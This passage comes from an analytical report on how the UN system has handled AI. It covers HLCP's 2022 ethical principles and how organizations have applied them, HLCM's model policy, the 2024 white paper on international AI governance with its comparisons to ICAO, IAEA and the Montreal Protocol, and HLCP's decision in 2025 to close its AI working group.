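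| 10. Inclusion and participation | Consult the people affected and promote gender equality | Ask applicants, including women who head households, what the form leaves out |

### When two principles conflict

Fairness and privacy conflict in this example. Suppose the agency suspects that the system ranks an ethnic minority too low, perhaps because the old surveys missed its villages. To test this, the agency needs to know which applicants belong to the minority. But if an armed group in a conflict zone stole a list of households by ethnicity, people could die. If the agency doesn't collect the data, it may never notice the bias, and families who should have received food will go without.

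HLCP's drafting group described almost the same conflict to UNESCO's experts in 2020. The 2022 principles still give neither fairness nor privacy priority. The second principle helps somewhat, because it leads the agency to ask whether it needs the ethnicity of all 30,000 applicants. An anonymous survey of a few hundred households might reveal the bias at much lower risk. The UNESCO Recommendation goes slightly further by calling for a case-by-case assessment that takes account of proportionality and human rights, usually with the involvement of the people concerned.

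This gives the agency a reasonable way to reach a decision, but two careful agencies could follow it and decide differently. That is probably unavoidable when ten short principles have to cover both translation software and food aid. More detailed guidance for humanitarian work could narrow the range of acceptable decisions, and in 2022 HLCP's members asked for guidance on particular sectors.

The principle on human oversight is clearer on paper, since the official has to make the decision, but this may mean little in practice. Spending two minutes on each of 30,000 applications would take the official 1,000 hours. The official would more likely accept the top 10,000 and check only some cases near the cut-off, so the system would make most of the decisions. The drafting group warned in its 2020 comments that even an accurate algorithm can have discriminatory effects, for instance if automated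 welfare decisions keep people in need from talking properly to a case worker. A complaints desk with enough staff might therefore protect applicants better than an official's signature.

### How UN organizations have used the principles

The clearest sign of uptake is the work of HLCM, the management committee. After a joint session with HLCP in 2023, HLCM set up a task force on the use of AI in the UN system. Under its terms of reference (CEB, 2024), the task force was to write a model policy that aligned with the principles. Razali and Eales, two staff representatives on the task force, explain in *HLCM Task Force on the use of AI in the UN System* that the policy was meant to be "operational", so that organizations could use it to guide their work.

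HLCM adopted a Framework for a Model Policy in October 2024, according to CEB (2025). An annex contains HLCP's ten principles, which makes them part of the management committee's guidance. The framework is a template, so each organization still has to write its own policy and decide how strict to make it. HLCM's adoption does not show how many have done so.

The task force also prepared CEB's *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (2024). It found that many organizations were developing AI tools for their own needs and risked duplicating one another's work. The report includes criteria from the World Intellectual Property Organization for judging the risks of commercial AI products and a questionnaire for deciding which AI projects deserve priority, both of which could help an official apply the principles. But it mainly surveys projects and technologies, and no chapter is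 about whether the projects comply with the principles.

There is less evidence from individual organizations. In a statement of 21 September 2022, soon after CEB endorsed the principles, the World Food Programme (WFP, 2022) called them "groundbreaking" and expected them to provide greater certainty in making AI serve the people WFP helps. WFP gave no example in the statement of a project that the principles had changed.

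A more concrete example is AnswerMate, a chatbot that the International Labour Organization's training centre built to help staff find information in the centre's statute, policies and circulars. In a one-page description, ITCILO (2024) lists the UN principles among the chatbot's foundations, along with safeguards such as a disclaimer about its limits and monitoring by the people responsible for the documents. An official can check these safeguards. But the description comes from the centre itself, and a mistake about an internal circular usually does far less damage than one about food aid.

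Other parts of the UN system have written their own guidance. The United Nations Evaluation Group, a network of the units that evaluate UN programmes, has issued five ethical principles for using AI in evaluations (UNEG, 2025). HLCP's members wanted roughly this kind of more specialized guidance in 2022, although a new list for every profession could leave staff unsure which one to follow.

In March 2025, the UN also updated its advice to staff on generative AI, which produces text and images. The opening of its *Updated UN Guidance on the Use of AI Tools at Work* (2025) links responsible use to the Pact for the Future, the Global Digital Compact and recent General Assembly resolutions, but not to the 2022 principles. Governments adopted the texts cited in the opening, which may be why the UN put them first.

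### Enforcement and practice

The ninth principle leaves enforcement largely to each organization, which should have its own arrangements for audits, impact assessments and investigations. UN organizations generally have immunity from national courts, so a rejected applicant in the hypothetical case could probably not sue the agency and would depend on the agency's complaints procedure. The members who called for legal accountability and monitoring in 2022 were right that these were missing, and neither HLCP nor HLCM appears to have since created a body that can investigate breaches across the system.

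The UN now has much more AI to oversee. The number of AI projects that UN organizations reported rose by about 80 per cent between 2023 and 2024, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), though better reporting may explain part of the increase. *UN agencies embrace AI as budgets fall and staff demand rises* (Smith, January 2026) describes agencies expanding their use of AI as their budgets are cut. Cuts give an agency a reason to automate, but also leave it less money for bias tests, audits and consultations with the people affected.

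An independent review would be the best way to find out whether organizations follow the principles. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit could carry one out. Its annual report for 2025 describes it as the only external, independent oversight mechanism that covers all its participating organizations (Joint Inspection Unit, 2026). The unit does not appear to have published a review of how they apply the AI principles. Such a review could sample projects and check whether each agency had considered a simpler method, tested for bias and told people that it was using AI. It could also check whether any agency had changed or abandoned a system because of the principles, which can't be determined from the WFP statement, the AnswerMate description or HLCM's model policy.

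## Governance: the white paper and the end of the working group

The 2022 principles apply to people who work for the UN, not to a company that trains a language model or a government that uses one to screen visa applications. "AI governance" usually means rules for cases like these. UN officials can't write such rules for governments, but they can advise on them, and their organizations have decades of experience with rules for aircraft, medicines and nuclear material.

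HLCP turned to governance in 2023, when generative AI was spreading quickly. Some experts wanted new international bodies for AI, often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Others thought existing institutions could do the job. HLCP's working group on AI wrote a white paper that leans heavily towards the second view. HLCP approved the paper in March 2024 and ended the group's mandate about a year and a half later.

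### The joint session of October 2023

HLCP and HLCM met together in Copenhagen on 4 October 2023. Inger Andersen and HLCM's chair, Catherine Pollard, presided. They discussed the "use and governance" of AI and related technologies, according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the HLCP-HLCM Joint Session* (2023).

HLCP and HLCM divided the work between two groups. The IAWG-AI working group would write a white paper on AI governance for HLCP's session in March 2024. HLCM's new task force would develop a common framework for the UN's own use of AI, share knowledge, pool technical skills and possibly build a generative AI platform for the whole UN system.

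The deadline for the white paper was tight because the Secretary-General had also set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI. CEB expected the Advisory Body's draft report by the end of 2023 and its final report before the Summit of the Future in September 2024 (UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, 2024). The working group gave its preliminary findings to the Advisory Body's co-chairs in December 2023, three months before HLCP discussed the full draft of the white paper.

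This division of labour made sense, but the two tasks overlap. An agency that has never bought or tested an AI system will probably give a ministry poor advice on regulating one. In the working group's survey, 37 UN entities were using or exploring AI, and about a quarter of them had no internal guidance on it.

### The white paper's question and evidence

The working group's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, 2024) examines which of the UN's existing institutional models, functions and rules could help govern AI internationally. This question is narrower than how the world should govern AI, and it was likely to produce a list of things the UN already does. The working group acknowledged that it had not assessed the quality of the UN's instruments or compared them with those of other international bodies.

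Most of the evidence also came from inside the UN. The working group sent a survey to 57 entities and received 44 replies. It then interviewed ten of these entities for 45 to 60 minutes each, chosen partly for the depth of their answers. It also reviewed outside research on international institutions. Because the organizations were describing the value of their own work, the white paper is more useful as an inventory than as evidence that UN rules are effective.

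The inventory is long. Respondents named over 50 laws and other instruments, which the working group sorted by how closely they relate to AI:

- Some deal with AI directly, such as UNESCO's Recommendation, WHO's guidance on AI in health and more than 100 technical standards from ITU.
- Others deal with related subjects, including data protection and cybersecurity.
- A third group consists of general international law that can apply to AI, above all human rights treaties.

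The treaties have the most legal force. The working group thought that the UN convention on discrimination against women could cover a company's automated hiring system if it rejected women because of their sex. But the convention binds governments, not companies, so a rejected applicant still depends on her own country's laws and courts.

The working group also found that people harmed by AI had no internationally coordinated way to seek redress. It suggested that an international or regional committee could hear complaints from people who had exhausted their options in their own countries.

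### Comparisons with other regimes

The working group next identified four functions that a system of AI governance would have to perform, and looked at institutions that already perform each one in other fields.

| Function | Main models | Lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | IPCC and IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity | Independent experts from many fields can help governments agree on the facts and on what to do |
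| Norms and standards | ITU, UNESCO, the International Labour Organization and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Governments, companies and other affected groups should take part in setting standards |
| Regulation, monitoring and enforcement | The UN's aviation, shipping and nuclear agencies (ICAO, IMO and IAEA) | Their audit methods are useful, but AI is harder to track and governments agree less about its safety |
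| Development | The Global Fund, the physics laboratory CERN, the UN Development Programme and IAEA | Countries can pool money for expensive research, and aid should fit each country's needs |

The working group used CERN, which costs over a billion Swiss francs a year, to argue that countries should share the cost of AI research for the public good. But it put the cost of training a large language model at $2.4 million to $4 million, which many governments could afford on their own. The most advanced models already cost far more in 2024, and using those figures would have strengthened the argument.

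The Montreal Protocol is a better comparison, although it also shows why AI is difficult to govern. The working group attributed the treaty's success partly to its narrow subject, since governments could agree to replace particular chemicals in refrigerators. It suggested similarly separating AI uses for the public good, such as climate modelling, from commercial and military ones. This may work for a specialized climate model, but it works less well for a general-purpose model, which can help one user write a vaccine leaflet and another write malicious software.

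### What carries over from aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the clearest example of what the working group thought AI governance could borrow. Member states elect ICAO's Council, which adopts safety standards by a two-thirds majority. States must then follow a standard unless they register disapproval or notify ICAO that their own rules differ. Airlines and manufacturers can comment on a draft but have no vote. ICAO audits how well each state oversees aviation.

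ICAO can't punish a state that fails an audit, but other states can act on the result. The United States, for example, can ban flights from a country that doesn't meet ICAO standards. Most governments write the standards into national law.

The working group saw two obstacles to copying this model. The first is political. Governments have spent decades agreeing on what makes flying safe, and no aircraft may carry passengers until it meets those criteria. They have no such agreement on AI, and companies release new models at record speed. The second is technical. An inspector can find and examine an aircraft, but an AI model can exist in thousands of copies, some small enough to run on a laptop.

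Governments could remove the first obstacle by agreeing on safety thresholds, but the second would remain for any model that a developer had already released for public download.

Even so, the working group thought AI regulators could learn from how ICAO, IMO and IAEA run their audits: how many staff they need, what skills those staff have, what is on the checklist and what happens after a failed audit. Regulators could also study how member states vote on standards and revise them, as they have done for aircraft noise.

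One discouraging lesson is that some standards take several years to introduce, test and adopt. The working group found faster procedures elsewhere, such as at ITU, which can approve some technical standards in as little as five weeks. But the group conceded that moving quickly on a small project is very different from moving quickly with every member state involved.

The working group did not discuss a possible AI equivalent of the American flight ban. A country with a large market could refuse AI products from places with weak oversight, which would give an international audit some force without a new enforcement agency. This would work better for paid services than for models that people can download for free.

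### Catastrophic risk

The executive summary mentions that many world leaders had voiced concern about existential risks from AI, but the working group gave the subject little attention. In the main text, it called for further deliberation on the UN's role in dealing with such risks and with complex AI-driven attacks on states. The recommendations are more cautious, leaving open "whether the UN System can play a role" at all. The working group also suggested that the UN's emergency procedures, such as the refugee agency's rapid release of funds, held lessons for extreme incidents like a large AI-driven attack on critical infrastructure.

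An annex describes ten risks, including opaque systems, job losses and energy use. The list does not include human extinction or the loss of human control over AI. In the survey, most respondents put bias, discrimination and the digital divide among the top three risks for the UN to address.

These priorities probably reflect what UN organizations already do. Several have mandates on discrimination or poverty, and none was set up to prevent an AI catastrophe. HLCP had heard in March 2017 that AI might threaten humanity's existence, and seven years later its working group advised the UN to discuss whether it had a role.

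### Fifteen recommendations and no new institution

The white paper ends with six general recommendations and nine specific ones. In the general ones, the working group said AI governance should rest on international law, build on the UN's existing work, cover both benefits and risks, and connect with rules on data.

The white paper's specific recommendations are mostly for UN organizations themselves. The organizations should present their instruments to governments as a single "toolbox", explain how existing rules apply to AI, link their online observatories and hire more AI experts. They should also offer "sandboxes" where governments and others can develop common ways of testing AI systems for risk.

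None of the 15 recommendations calls for a new international body. The working group's main argument was that governments take a long time to negotiate treaties, while AI changes quickly. It also pointed out that UN agencies know their own sectors, which is an advantage in deciding how to test an AI tool for cervical cancer screening. This second argument is weaker for a general-purpose model that doctors, teachers and police officers all use, because no single agency is responsible for it. More than 40 UN entities took part in the work, so it is unsurprising that they favoured leaving the job with existing agencies.

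The recommendations omit some of the bolder ideas in the main text. The working group saw "a case for globally coordinated minimum safety standards" and for certifying AI systems, especially high-risk ones, but recommended neither. It also left out the complaints committee.

### The debate in March 2024

HLCP discussed the draft in New York on 11 and 12 March 2024, after a dialogue with Philip Thigo, a member of the Advisory Body. According to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-seventh session* (2024), Thigo was especially interested in funding, because AI needs expensive data, computing power and staff, and many governments had little to spend. He also saw a role for the UN, particularly in sector-specific uses of AI. HLCP's members suggested that the Advisory Body draw on the white paper.

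Members strongly supported the draft, with no serious disagreement on record. They added risks to the list, including effects on financial stability, peace and international shipping, and warned that AI could make it harder to distinguish civilian from malicious uses. Tomas Lamanauskas of ITU, who co-chaired the working group with Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO, acknowledged gaps in governance, for example in international security.

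According to the UN Chief Executives Board (CEB), HLCP approved the white paper subject to members' final comments, and CEB later endorsed it. HLCP also asked its secretariat to send the finished text to the Advisory Body. Andersen stressed that the two processes were separate.

### The Advisory Body's report and governments' questions

The Advisory Body published its final report in September 2024. Like the working group, it wanted AI governance to rest on the UN Charter and human rights. But it was more willing to propose new structures, including an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a global fund for AI and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. HLCP had discussed an expert panel and a global fund in 2017, and several members had opposed the fund.

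It is hard to tell how much the white paper influenced this report. According to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-eighth session* (2024), Ramos said that the Advisory Body's many references to UN instruments were based on the white paper's analysis. She co-chaired the group that wrote the white paper, so she knew it well but was not a neutral judge. The working group had also used the Advisory Body's interim report, including its list of seven functions for AI governance, so similarities between the two texts could reflect influence in either direction.

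Governments asked about the work at a meeting of the UN Committee for Programme and Coordination (CPC) on 21 May 2024, two months after HLCP approved the white paper. According to CPC, delegations asked about the working group's timelines and what was said at the joint session about the UN's own use of AI. One asked when HLCM's framework would be ready and whether member states or the public would be able to see it. These basic questions suggest that some governments knew little about the work at that point.

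One delegation made a more substantive objection to a different HLCP project, on data. It argued that international law did not currently recognize the concept of "international data governance" grounded in human rights, and that governments were still negotiating the subject. This affects the white paper too, because the working group wanted to link AI governance to data governance and base it on human rights law. The objection has some force against a new concept that UN officials have developed, but much less against applying existing treaties on privacy or discrimination to AI, since the governments that ratified them have already accepted those duties.

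### Twelve more months

HLCP had asked the working group for a plan to improve coordination on AI governance. By the time the committee discussed the plan in Madrid on 7 and 8 October 2024, governments had adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that also covers AI. The Compact proposed a new office to coordinate digital work across the UN system. Andersen reminded members that carrying out the Compact was not HLCP's job.

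Members wanted the working group to continue for another 12 months but thought its plan was too broad. They asked for a few activities that it could finish in a year, and some suggested leaving practical projects and contact with governments to other bodies. They also wanted more detail on the toolbox and the sandboxes, and a clearer account of how the group would relate to the proposed office. Andersen suggested that the group consider revisiting the 2019 road map on AI capacity.

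HLCP extended the mandate for 12 months and sent the plan back for revision. It approved the new version in March 2025.

The main product of the final year was the UN AI Resource Hub, a searchable online catalogue of more than 700 AI initiatives from over 50 UN entities. An official planning a crop-disease app could use it to check whether another agency had already built one. The hub differs from the white paper's toolbox, which was meant to help governments find rules and guidance.

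### Why HLCP closed the group

HLCP formally ended the working group's mandate at its fiftieth session, in Vienna on 2 and 3 October 2025. According to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination (CEB)'s *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its fiftieth session* (2025), it did so because HLCP's subsidiary groups are temporary and exist for coordination inside the UN system. Andersen had told members at the previous session, months earlier, that the mandate would not continue, following guidance from the Secretary-General as chair of CEB.

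The rule about temporary groups explains only part of this. HLCP had closed its groups on data governance and future generations in October 2024, after they finished their tasks. But UN-Water and UN-Energy have lasted many years and still send HLCP progress reports. The point about internal coordination is more persuasive, because governments were setting up their own AI bodies and wanted the UN system to support them.

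In resolution 79/325, the General Assembly set out the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to arrange Secretariat support for both "within existing resources and mandates", drawing on capacities across the UN system, including those of the IAWG-AI. HLCP closed the working group shortly after the Assembly had named it as a source of help, though the request had given the group no separate mandate.

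ITU and UNESCO proposed to resolve this by turning the working group into a stand-alone body outside HLCP, with new terms of reference. Members strongly supported the proposal, but HLCP's formal decision covers only the end of the old mandate, and the two agencies still had to consult the group's members on the new terms. HLCP took a similar approach to organized crime at the same session, approving a common policy and leaving its implementation to a separate body under the UN's drugs and crime office.

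It is unclear whether the new AI body has started work. In June 2026, ITU's page *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI* still described the working group in the present tense, with more than 50 member entities and a role under resolution 79/325. The group may have continued outside HLCP, but the page also uses its old name and list of tasks, so ITU may not have updated the page.

### Coordination with less money

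Budget cuts were probably not the main reason for closing the group. HLCP did not cite them, and it had set the 12-month limit in October 2024 while waiting to see how governments would carry out the Compact. The cuts matter more for any successor. ITU and UNESCO had promised dedicated resources for the old group in 2024 and invited other organizations to contribute, but contributing became harder soon afterwards. According to FICSA, the UN system's workforce shrank by about 12 per cent between 2024 and 2025, largely because of budget cuts.

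HLCP also surveyed organizations about their programmes, and 74 per cent of those that replied expected changes in 2026, up from 63 per cent in 2025. Organizations reported concentrating on their core mandates and cutting back work that spans several fields. AI coordination spans several fields, and few organizations would count it as part of their core mandate.

When HLCP closed the working group, it set no date for returning to AI. The follow-up work it scheduled for its next session, in March 2026, was on demographic change and the least developed countries.
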